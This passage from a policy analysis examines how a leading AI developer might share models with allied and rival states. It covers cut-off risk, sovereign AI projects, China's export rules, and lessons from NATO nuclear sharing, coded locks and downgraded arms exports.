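Suppose a ministry values a service at $10 million a month, expects a sudden cut-off to cost it $60 million, and puts the chance of one at 5% a month. The expected loss is $3 million a month, so the service is worth $7 million a month to it. If the ministry can avoid that loss by keeping a substitute ready for $2 million a month, it will do so, and the service is then worth $8 million. But for a rival state, the substitute is its own frontier programme, which the leader wants it to slow or stop. If a deal forbade the substitute, the ministry would be $1 million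 a month worse off, and the leader would have to make up the difference. These figures are invented, and a single cut-off in 2026 is little evidence of the true monthly probability.

A contract could try to reduce q or c, for instance by requiring 90 days' notice, but in June this would have reduced neither. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, since a promise to a customer does not excuse a company from the law. Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders in Europe would have some value if an order lasted for months, but in June a judge would have had to rule within 19 days to help any customer. A contract could also provide for compensation, but that would not get a hospital's software running again, and suppliers usually exclude liability for obeying government orders.

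A treaty is a better instrument because it binds the government that orders the cut-off. It could require written reasons, a notice period and review by a neutral panel. But trade treaties commonly let a state set aside its obligations when it considers its essential security at stake, and Lutnick cited security in his letter. A state can also leave a treaty, as the United States left its agreement with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The recipient would be surer of continued service if it could hurt the leader in return. China, for example, could threaten to withhold rare earths, metals that many advanced industries need. But such a threat deters justified cut-offs as much as unreasonable ones.

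Any strong guarantee of access would limit the leader's freedom to act when it discovers a real danger, but the recipient wants protection from political or mistaken cut-offs. To satisfy both, somebody would have to distinguish justified cut-offs from the others quickly. In June, Anthropic and the US government had the same report from Amazon and could talk every day, yet they still disagreed about whether the flaw mattered. A panel that included a rival's officials would find it harder to agree, partly because the leader would be reluctant to show them how to get around the safeguards.

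A narrower promise would be easier to keep. The leader could reserve the right to withdraw its newest model at any time but promise to keep the previous generation running whatever happened. Anthropic's customers had roughly this in June, when they could fall back on Opus 4.8. The promise lowers c, because the recipient always has another model to switch to, and it reduces the leader's safety margin only slightly if the older model is close to what the rival can already build. The leader could still break the promise, so a recipient that wanted to keep the older model running even then would need its weights.

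## What recipient states ask for and what they build instead

Governments want more from an AI supplier than protection from being cut off. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make independent decisions about AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urges policymakers to think in terms of "partial sovereignty", because countries build their AI systems from both domestic and foreign parts. Autonomy can be split into at least six demands, and an offer may meet only some of them.

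### Six demands

*Continuity of service* means the model keeps working when relations with the supplier's government worsen. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that foreign reaction to the June cut-off focused more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangers that prompted the order. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that more countries are training their own models because they worry that foreign suppliers may cut them off.

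*Secrecy of data* matters to many governments because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data. Chatham House describes fear of such access as a growing reason for middle powers to prefer domestic computing and open models. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud runs inside the emirate on technology from Oracle, an American company. Deloitte, a consultancy on the project, said the aim was to keep sensitive government data from leaving. But the CLOUD Act covers data that an American company controls anywhere in the world, so local storage alone doesn't put it beyond the reach of American courts.

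Most countries see the freedom to modify a model as central to sovereignty over it, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. They want to "run, modify, and govern" a model at home without depending on a foreign company's API or licence. Language is a common reason to modify a model. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned model now translates the canton's confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

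*Freedom of military use* appears in fewer projects. CNAS lists a French defence AI programme and a Ukrainian defence data platform. American suppliers' terms usually restrict work on weapons, so a defence ministry would need an exemption or its own copy of a model.

Governments voice the demand for *ability to inspect* least when they explain these projects. CNAS lists their motives as security, the economy, culture and autonomy. Britain does ask to test American models before release, but testing a model's answers is different from examining its weights for hidden behaviour.

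*A path to one's own models* is the most ambitious demand. South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the top three AI powers and funds several companies' attempts to train models from scratch. A consortium led by SK Telecom built one of them, A.X K1, partly to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". It has 519 billion weights, uses 33 billion of them for each token, and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, training took about

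6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a fiftieth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. The consortium needed at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for the main phase of training, which took about 73 days. Many middle powers could afford that much computing.

Spending is better evidence than official statements of which demand a government cares about most, because the statements are often too general. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said his government's work would "boost the technological independence of Spain and Europe", which could refer to nearly all six demands.

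### How CNAS counts sovereign AI projects

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) records government-backed projects outside the United States and China that began or gained new investment after 1 December 2022. A project qualifies only if it has documented government support that includes money or other resources, explicitly aims to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, and involves substantial investment in computing, models or data. If the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to infrastructure or $250,000 to a model or dataset. If it isn't, the index relies on a documented route by which public resources reach the project and on signs of scale, such as the number of chips. It excludes announcements with no resources behind them and purchases of off-the-shelf API access.

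The first edition, which Chavez co-wrote, covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) breaks down how governments and their partners built those 50. They trained 17 from scratch, built 19 on an existing open-weight model and combined both methods in 4. The other 10 don't disclose their approach. The 23 projects that used an existing model named 36 base models in total, because some used several. Meta's Llama accounts for 14 of these, France's Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5.

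Of the 50 projects, 43 have released their weights or promised to. A leader that transferred weights to one of these governments would therefore need to explicitly ban the recipient from publishing any version it adapted.

CNAS's August 2026 update raises the total to 184 projects in 67 countries. It puts models built from scratch at about 40% of all model projects, "a new high", but also counts 21 such models among roughly 63 projects, which is a third. In the first edition, 21 of 50 projects, or 42%, trained a model wholly or partly from scratch. CNAS may have counted the mixed projects differently. The number of models built from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024, but these figures don't establish that their share rose in 2026.

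About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS says all of them lag far behind the frontier. Governments that train from scratch accept less capable models in return for control.

Most new money goes into computing infrastructure, which made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months. As these data centres open, more states will be able to run a hosted model or transferred weights. They will still depend on American hardware, since Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

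### What the counts leave out

The index can't show how much governments rely on API access, because CNAS excludes ordinary purchases of it. A ministry might fund a national language model but do most of its daily work on ChatGPT. The index also can't show how many governments want sovereignty, because it includes only projects with that aim.

Every project counts once, whether it is a $250,000 dataset or Abu Dhabi's cloud. Disclosed spending is much more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of it. CNAS warns that budgets are hard to compare and that announced projects may never happen.

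The index is weak evidence of what governments would choose if they had a better offer. None of them could have built on a leading closed model's weights, because no company was offering them for that use. A government that picked Llama may have mainly wanted weights, or it may have wanted a cheap starting point for a model in its own language. The index also excludes China, the most important recipient to consider in sharing AI with rivals.

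### China asks for Mythos

The closest thing to a request from a rival came in April 2026, when a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Claude Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. It had not released the model to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Officials at the White House National Security Council were alarmed to hear of the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report.

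The request was unofficial. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had organised the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, in which participants do not formally represent their governments. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, but the Chinese government has not confirmed this.

The representative reportedly asked for access, which could mean no more than an API account. With an account, Chinese experts could have looked for flaws in Chinese software before attackers found them, or for flaws to exploit in other countries' software. A leader could instead run the model on widely used Chinese software itself and report the flaws. This would meet the defensive need without sharing the model, but China would have to trust the leader to report everything it found.

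Chinese interest in Mythos continued after access was refused. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, described private Chinese fear of the model in August. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026), Chinese companies have sought to develop their own versions. They might have done so even with access to Mythos, since they would still have had reason to want a model nobody could take away.

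Chinese businesses have been less particular about control. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that startups and large technology companies in China got around Anthropic's restrictions to use Claude. A founder in Beijing lost access to Anthropic's programming tool the same week the company began asking some customers for photo identification, though he didn't know whether the new policy was the reason. An Anthropic executive put the cost of a September 2025 ban on Chinese-owned companies in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Companies evidently value API access even when they could lose it at any moment, but their choices are poor evidence of what the Chinese state would accept in return for slowing its own programme.

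### Beijing's rules for foreign models and for its own

MacCarthy reported that China has approved no American model. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to follow content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can block foreign services that don't comply. However, the measures exempt companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a deal limited to internal use would avoid some of these obstacles.

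Chinese law requires an official security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad, so Chinese ministries could use an American API only for less sensitive work unless Beijing made an exception. A model running in China could avoid this restriction if the supplier couldn't see the traffic.

On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the proposals target the best models and agents. The table combines the commerce ministry's account, as AsiaOne reports it, with details from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

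| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Serve foreigners through an API, website or app | Exempt |
| Deploy a model containing restricted technology abroad | Controlled, with simpler licensing for Chinese companies' own data centres |
| Export open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Share technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
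| Export core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data | Banned |
| Export core technology of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure | Banned |

Beijing treats API access as the safest form of export, unlike the US Commerce Department in its June letter to Anthropic. As a recipient, China would presumably likewise see an API offer as the arrangement in which the supplier gives up least.

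China's commerce ministry described its proposed revision of export controls as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). CNAS (2026) sees a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models. It notes that the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options went as far as barring public release. The consultation on the draft export controls closed on 15 November, but exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day Beijing published the draft.

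### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and their governments' agreements on AI concern warnings and limits. In September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

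On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, but not what the word means. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

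Neither government has announced a plan to share models. Washington tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests it still wants to slow China by withholding technology. Exchanging testing methods could still be useful if the two governments ever discussed a transfer, because the recipient would need a way to check what it was getting.

### Free weights as diplomacy

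A third country that dislikes the terms of an American API can download a Chinese model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and cites a British estimate from July that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Many ministries would care less about that delay than about keeping the model and their data under their own control.

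China gains from this too. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China can't match American hardware, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies entered foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia's government later needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain a strong bargaining position. The comparison fits the chips and cloud services around a model better than the weights, because a country that has downloaded weights can keep running them without the supplier's help. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* nevertheless warns Europeans that uncritical use of Chinese models would replace one dependency with another. Europeans would still rely on China for new versions.

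So far, countries have more often mixed suppliers than switched from one to another. Qwen appeared in one project in CNAS's index before 2025, and in one new project per quarter during 2025. The United Arab Emirates used Qwen for K2-Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, a few months after the country agreed to host OpenAI's Stargate data centre. American base models remain more common overall.

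In the earlier invented example, an American API service is worth $8 million a month to a ministry after the cost of preparing for a cut-off. If a free downloaded model is worth more than that after running costs, the ministry will use it instead. The risk of a cut-off reduces the service's value by a fifth, so the ministry could switch to the free model even if it would prefer the American service with guaranteed access. A better guarantee of access could therefore win over third countries as effectively as a better model.

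China's proposed controls may weaken this competition, and so may companies' own decisions. Chavez notes that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach and that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. If competition weakens, countries may find fewer good replacements for the models they have already downloaded.

### What each arrangement could give an ally and a rival

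A hosted deployment may satisfy most of an ally's demands, because the leader can trust an ally with privacy and some military uses. A rival's demands for secrecy and continuity conflict with the leader's need to watch for distillation and be able to stop the service, so only a weight transfer would meet most of the rival's demands.

| Demand | Recipient | API access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer |
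|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of service | Ally | Weak, since one order can end it | Good at an air-gapped site, until the licence expires | Full, for that version |
| Continuity of service | Rival | Weak, and the leader would insist on a right to withdraw | Until an expiry date that the leader would probably set early | Full, for that version |
| Secrecy of data | Ally | Depends on the supplier's promises and American law | Good if the ally's own staff run the site | Good |
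| Secrecy of data | Rival | Poor if the supplier looks for distillation | Good only if the leader gives up monitoring | Good |
| Freedom to modify | Ally | Fine-tuning through the supplier | Within the supplier's limits | Full |
| Freedom to modify | Rival | Little, because fine-tuning could increase leakage | Little, for the same reason | Full |
| Military use | Ally | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it | Yes, in practice |
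| Military use | Rival | Forbidden, and the supplier can look for it | Forbidden, but hard to detect at an air-gapped site | Yes, in practice |
| Ability to inspect | Either | Tests of the model's answers | Tests of the answers, in private at an air-gapped site | The weights, but probably not the training data |
| Path to own models | Either | Help with research, and distillation if the supplier doesn't stop it | The same, with less chance of detection | A model to study and adapt, without the methods for training the next one |

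## Nuclear sharing and dual-key custody

The United States has stored nuclear weapons on its allies' soil since 1954, while reserving for its president the decision to use them. This resembles a hosted deployment, because the weapon is within the host's reach and the owner relies on guards, locks and agreements to keep control of it. Hosted AI is only a few years old, while nuclear sharing has a record of more than 70 years, including a period when the controls existed mostly on paper.

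### American bombs on European bases

The weapon is the B61-12, a bomb dropped from fighter aircraft. American airmen guard and maintain the bombs in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. The host supplies the base and, in most countries, the aircraft and pilots that would carry them in a war. NATO (2026) describes American control and custody of the weapons as "absolute".

Before anyone could use a bomb, NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every member except France, would have to approve the mission, and the American president would have to authorise it. The American squadron would then unlock the bomb and hand it to the host's air force. Under guidelines from 1962, the United States consults its allies first if there is time. A host can refuse to let its pilots fly, but it can't order an attack. A NATO factsheet from 2022 describes the arrangement as sharing a mission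 and its political decisions, and "not the sharing of nuclear weapons".

Governments don't publish the numbers, so the table gives estimates. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) is the source for the established hosts, and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) is the source for the newer estimate for Britain.

| Host | Air bases | Estimated bombs | Who would fly them |
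|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kleine Brogel | 10–15 | Belgium |
| Germany | Büchel | 10–15 | Germany |
| Italy | Aviano and Ghedi | 30–45 | The United States from Aviano, Italy from Ghedi |
| Netherlands | Volkel | 10–15 | The Netherlands |
| Turkey | Incirlik | 20–30 | The United States, which would have to fly aircraft in |
| Britain | Lakenheath | None yet, or about 20 | The United States |

The United States has about 100 nuclear weapons in Europe, or 120 if the bombs have already reached Lakenheath. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the same range for January 2026. The number peaked in 1971 at more than 7,000.

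NATO's nuclear sharing is growing again. Satellite images in the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) show a new security fence going up around as many as 22 shelters with vaults at Lakenheath. Britain also plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that could carry American bombs from the early 2030s. Poland and Lithuania confirmed in June 2026 that they were discussing a larger nuclear role, though Poland denied any plan to host weapons (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

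### Two keys and a "token custody"

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, NATO accepted an American plan to store warheads close to allied forces. American custodians would keep the warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft until the president released them. The United States also gave allies missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and kits to convert their fighter-bombers, according to PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025).

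Britain received 60 Thor missiles, which the Royal Air Force operated between 1959 and 1963. Launching one with a live warhead took two keys. A British officer turned one to start the launch sequence, and an American officer turned the other to arm the warhead. Either officer could therefore block a nuclear launch, and the arrangement was meant to stop either from carrying one out alone. Italy hosted 30 Jupiter missiles and Turkey 15 on similar terms. The safeguard depended on the American officer keeping control of his key on a base run by the host's armed forces.

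Allied aircraft were harder to control. Some stood on the runway loaded with bombs, ready to take off within minutes, so the rule about keeping warheads and aircraft apart was no longer a safeguard. In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, found that some allies could launch the weapons on their own. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with the inspectors, later recalled one young American soldier with a rifle guarding several loaded aircraft.

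At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons and the United States had "just a token custody". He worried most about host countries with unstable governments, where officers might seize weapons in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt".

Historians disagree about how this happened. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that President Eisenhower wanted the European allies to have real control of nuclear weapons, and deliberately let custody become loose because American law didn't allow him to hand the weapons over openly. A simpler explanation is that commanders wanted aircraft in the air within minutes and treated custody rules as an obstacle. The committee's findings fit both accounts. It discovered that the Defense Department had made agreements with allies outside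 the recognised legal channels and hadn't told Congress.

### What the coded locks could prevent

Kennedy halted new deliveries to allied forces after the inspection. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that by May 1962 he had decided to resume them. On 6 June, in *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (The White House, 1962), he ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, including those of American units.

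Most bombs and long-range warheads were to get an electromechanical lock that disabled the weapon until someone entered a numerical code. On bombs that were hard to convert, technicians would instead fit a combination lock over the arming plug's socket and keep the plug in a self-destructing safe. The government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks in a memo attached to the order. A lock might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised firing by troops. He left the legal question to others. He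 warned that no lock could fully protect a seized weapon unless the weapon also destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Modern locks use codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock allowed, say, ten tries, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. But a state with a stolen bomb in its laboratory would take it apart instead of guessing. Even if the state never opened the lock, it would have the plutonium or uranium and a design to study.

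The locks also created a risk for the United States. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American troops could find their own weapons useless if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Holifield's inspectors had found one base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that commanders could give the codes to the American custodians on site in an emergency, which would restore readiness but lower security to its earlier level. An expiry date on a hosted model involves the same trade-off between control and reliability.

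The locks were not ready for the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, since the earliest completion date in Wiesner's memo was June 1963. Kennedy instead ordered the Americans guarding the Jupiters not to fire without his permission, and to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to. He then removed the missiles from Turkey as part of his secret settlement with Moscow.

Nobody is known to have seized or fired an American weapon in Europe since then, but this is weak evidence that the locks work, because no host is known to have tried. The closest thing to Holifield's revolt came in July 2016, after a failed coup in Turkey. The Turkish government cut mains power to Incirlik for about a week and arrested the base's Turkish commander. American troops stayed in control of the vaults and ran the base on generators.

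When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had thousands of warheads on its territory, while Moscow kept the launch codes for the long-range missiles. Ukraine had its own missile engineers, and Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes how seriously officials on all sides took the possibility that it would gain control of the weapons. Ukraine gave them up by 1996 in return for security assurances, compensation and fuel for its power stations. Moscow's hold on the codes gave the governments time to negotiate but did not settle who would end up with the weapons.

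### West Germany stays non-nuclear

NATO says nuclear sharing helped keep more European countries from building nuclear weapons. West Germany was the main worry. It had promised in 1954 not to make them on its own territory, but in 1957 and 1958 it secretly discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended the talks when he came to power in France. West Germany then trained its pilots to carry American bombs, and in 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

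Scholars differ on why West Germany did not acquire nuclear weapons. Gene Gerzhoy, in a 2015 article in *International Security*, gives most weight to American threats to withdraw military protection. Trachtenberg attributes the outcome to a wider settlement in 1963, in which American troops stayed in Germany, the Soviet Union accepted the position of West Berlin, and West Germany remained non-nuclear. Catherine Kelleher's *Germany and the Politics of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) suggests that Bonn mainly wanted influence and equal status, which nuclear sharing would have been better suited to provide.

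Nuclear sharing did not always stop a country from building its own arsenal. French forces in Germany used American weapons under American custody while France was developing its own. Sharing was not always necessary either, since Sweden, which was outside NATO, gave up its weapons programme without ever hosting an American bomb.

The Soviet Union also influenced NATO's nuclear sharing through the NPT negotiations, where it wanted to make sure West Germany never got control of nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues describe how it made clear in 1966 that it didn't object to consultation, planning and training within NATO, while the United States promised never to give up its veto over launching its own weapons. The two rivals then wrote the treaty's first two articles together, to allow existing arrangements to continue but ban any transfer of control. In recent years, Russia has accused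 NATO of violating those articles.

### Ships with a veto, and missiles without one

In the early 1960s, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Allies would have owned and paid for part of the fleet, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing. West Germany was keen, France was hostile and Britain was reluctant. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964. Because of the veto, the fleet would not have given any ally its own deterrent, and allies content with American protection had little reason to pay for it.

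France's leaders had begun preparing to build their own bomb before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France tested one in February 1960. De Gaulle refused to let the United States store nuclear weapons in France without French control over them, so the American air force moved about 200 aircraft to Britain and West Germany. Richard Ullman revealed in a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* that from the early 1970s, American officials secretly helped French weapon designers by listening to their ideas and telling them whether they were on the right track. The two sides exchanged no designs. A rival's engineers could learn from an API in the same way, by describing an experiment and asking whether it was likely to work.

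Britain got much more. When the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile the British had planned to buy, Kennedy agreed in December 1962 to sell them Polaris missiles instead. Britain built the submarines and warheads itself and assigned the force to NATO. It kept the right to use the force alone when its supreme national interests were at stake, and no American holds a second key. The Polaris sale is the closest nuclear counterpart to a weight transfer, and the buyer was a trusted ally that already had nuclear weapons.

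The sale didn't end Britain's dependence. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, British submarines draw their Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and their warhead is thought to be a slightly modified American design. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the force would last months rather than years if the United States completely stopped cooperating. A country with a model's weights would be better off at first, since it could keep running the model until its chips wore out. But the model would be far behind the frontier after ten years, an age at which a missile is still a powerful weapon.

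### CIRUS and the meaning of "peaceful"

Canada lost control of a technology it had given to a non-aligned state. In 1956, it agreed to supply India with CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no right to inspect the reactor. India also made some of the reactor's fuel itself.

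Running a reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day, so CIRUS at full power could make

40 × 0.9 = 36 grams a day

India's first nuclear device is thought to have contained about six kilograms of plutonium, roughly 167 days of output from the Canadian-supplied reactor. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium, so it had everything it needed to use the reactor in a way Canada had not intended.

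In 1971, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful. She declined to say how the agreement would apply to a hypothetical case. India exploded its device on 18 May 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. This delayed India's power stations, but Indian engineers finished a reactor that Canada had left incomplete, and CIRUS ran until 2010. In response to the test, the main nuclear exporters also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common rules for later sales but could not recover the plutonium India already had.

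A leader that transferred weights "for civilian use" would face a harder version of the same problem. A reactor has to run for months to make enough plutonium for a bomb, and inspectors can measure its fuel. A ministry could switch a model from hospital scheduling to military planning within hours, without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

### Custody, locks and vetoes for a hosted model

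| Nuclear sharing | Counterpart for a hosted model | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| An American squadron guards the bombs | The leader's guards and technicians, or a sealed server without them | A rival would probably refuse to admit the guards |
| A code unlocks the bomb | An encryption key, which the company sends after attestation | The model needs its key in daily use; the bomb needs its code only in war |
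| Allied aircraft and pilots deliver it | The recipient provides the building, electricity and staff, and sometimes the chips | The recipient benefits every day |
| The president can withhold release | The leader can stop renewing permission | A refusal interrupts work that is already under way |
| The host can refuse to fly | The recipient can cut the power | Very little |
| The United States consults allies if there is time | The leader gives notice before a cut-off | In June 2026, Anthropic's customers got almost none |

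The comparison's greatest weakness is that a model has to be unlocked every day. A bomb deters attacks on its host even while locked in a vault, but a ministry can't use a locked model. To provide a service, the leader has to keep the working weights inside the recipient's building, where they are exposed to the physical attacks described earlier.

A standby deployment would be closer to nuclear sharing. The leader could store an encrypted model at the recipient's site and send the key only in an agreed emergency, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack. Until then, the recipient couldn't read the file. This arrangement would be safer than handing over a locked bomb, which still contains usable nuclear material. But it would give the recipient very little autonomy, and the protection would weaken once the leader sent the key.

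Copying also makes a single failure more serious. A host that stole one of 100 bombs would have one bomb, but a host that extracted the weights from one of 100 servers could run the model on every suitable chip it owned. The United States could also count the Jupiter missiles, and later thousands of other weapons, as it brought them home, which it couldn't do with copies of a model.

Finally, nearly all of these hosts were allies that depended on the United States for their defence, and breaking the rules would have put that protection at risk. A rival has no such protection to lose. The Soviet Union's help to China shows how quickly an ally can become a rival. In 1957 it promised China a sample bomb and technical data. As relations collapsed, it withdrew the promise in 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. China tested its own bomb in 1964, partly thanks to the training and equipment it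 had already received.

### What still applies to rivals

Custody can weaken without anyone deciding to break an agreement. By 1960, pressure to keep nuclear weapons ready had weakened American custody of them, even though the host governments were friendly and American soldiers were present. At a hosted AI site, the pressure would come from ministries that wanted faster repairs, fewer interruptions and more servers. A leader would need independent inspectors who could stop the service. In the nuclear case, a visit by the Joint Committee led Kennedy to stop deliveries.

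A lock mainly delays unauthorized use, so its value depends on what the owner can do in the meantime. In Turkey in 2016, American troops were on the base to protect the vaults. In Ukraine, governments had several years to negotiate. If a rival seized a server, the leader could cut off updates and chips but couldn't send guards into the building, which is another reason to host an older model.

A country that wants independence is also unlikely to give up its national programme for a service that someone else can veto. France kept building its bomb, and few countries wanted to join the Multilateral Force because the veto remained. The countries that accepted the veto mostly wanted protection or influence. A rival might likewise accept a hosted model as a useful tool and keep training its own.

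The US-Soviet agreement behind the NPT may be the most useful precedent, because it was a bargain between rivals about what each could give to other states. The United States and China could promise not to give frontier weights to third states, while still selling those states API access. Each could compete for customers without worrying that the other was spreading models nobody could withdraw. Compliance would be harder to check than it was in the 1960s, because a copy of a model doesn't need a guarded vault that satellites can see, as a bomb does.

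## Downgraded exports, from fighter aircraft to AI chips

A supplier that can't keep custody of what it exports can sell a weaker version instead. It earns money, spreads its development costs and ties the buyer to its spare parts and standards, while keeping the better version at home. Governments have tried this with tanks, fighter aircraft, satellite signals, encryption software and AI chips. A lagged-generation offer would apply the same idea to AI models.

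Let h be the quality of the version the seller keeps, q the quality of the export version, and f the quality of the best alternative the buyer can get or make. The sale makes sense to both sides while

f < q < h

If the exported version is worse than what the buyer can make or get elsewhere, the buyer has no reason to accept it. If it is as good as the version the seller keeps for itself, the seller has given up its edge. The range between these two limits shrinks whenever the buyer finds another supplier or improves its own product.

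### Export tanks and the F-16/79

The Soviet Union sold many customers simplified versions of its T-72 tank. The defector who wrote as Viktor Suvorov called such exports "monkey models" in *Inside the Soviet Army* (1982). Iraq's T-72Ms had weaker turret armour than the tanks in Soviet divisions, and their crews fired older ammunition. Most buyers accepted the downgrades because they depended on Moscow for credit, parts and training, so f was low.

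At the Battle of 73 Easting in Iraq on 26 February 1991, one American cavalry troop destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing any of its own. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in a 1996 article that such lopsided results required serious Iraqi mistakes as well as American technology, so the battle is weak evidence of how much the downgrade mattered. The battle still damaged the T-72's reputation. After the Soviet collapse, Russia needed money and faced Western competitors, and it sold India a version of the Su-30 fighter that was in some respects more advanced than the aircraft in its own air force.

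US President Jimmy Carter restricted exports of advanced weapons in 1977, but in January 1980 he let companies develop an intermediate fighter for foreign buyers. General Dynamics responded with the F-16/79, a downgraded F-16 whose 1950s engine, the J79, gave about a quarter less thrust. Northrop developed a competitor, later called the F-20.

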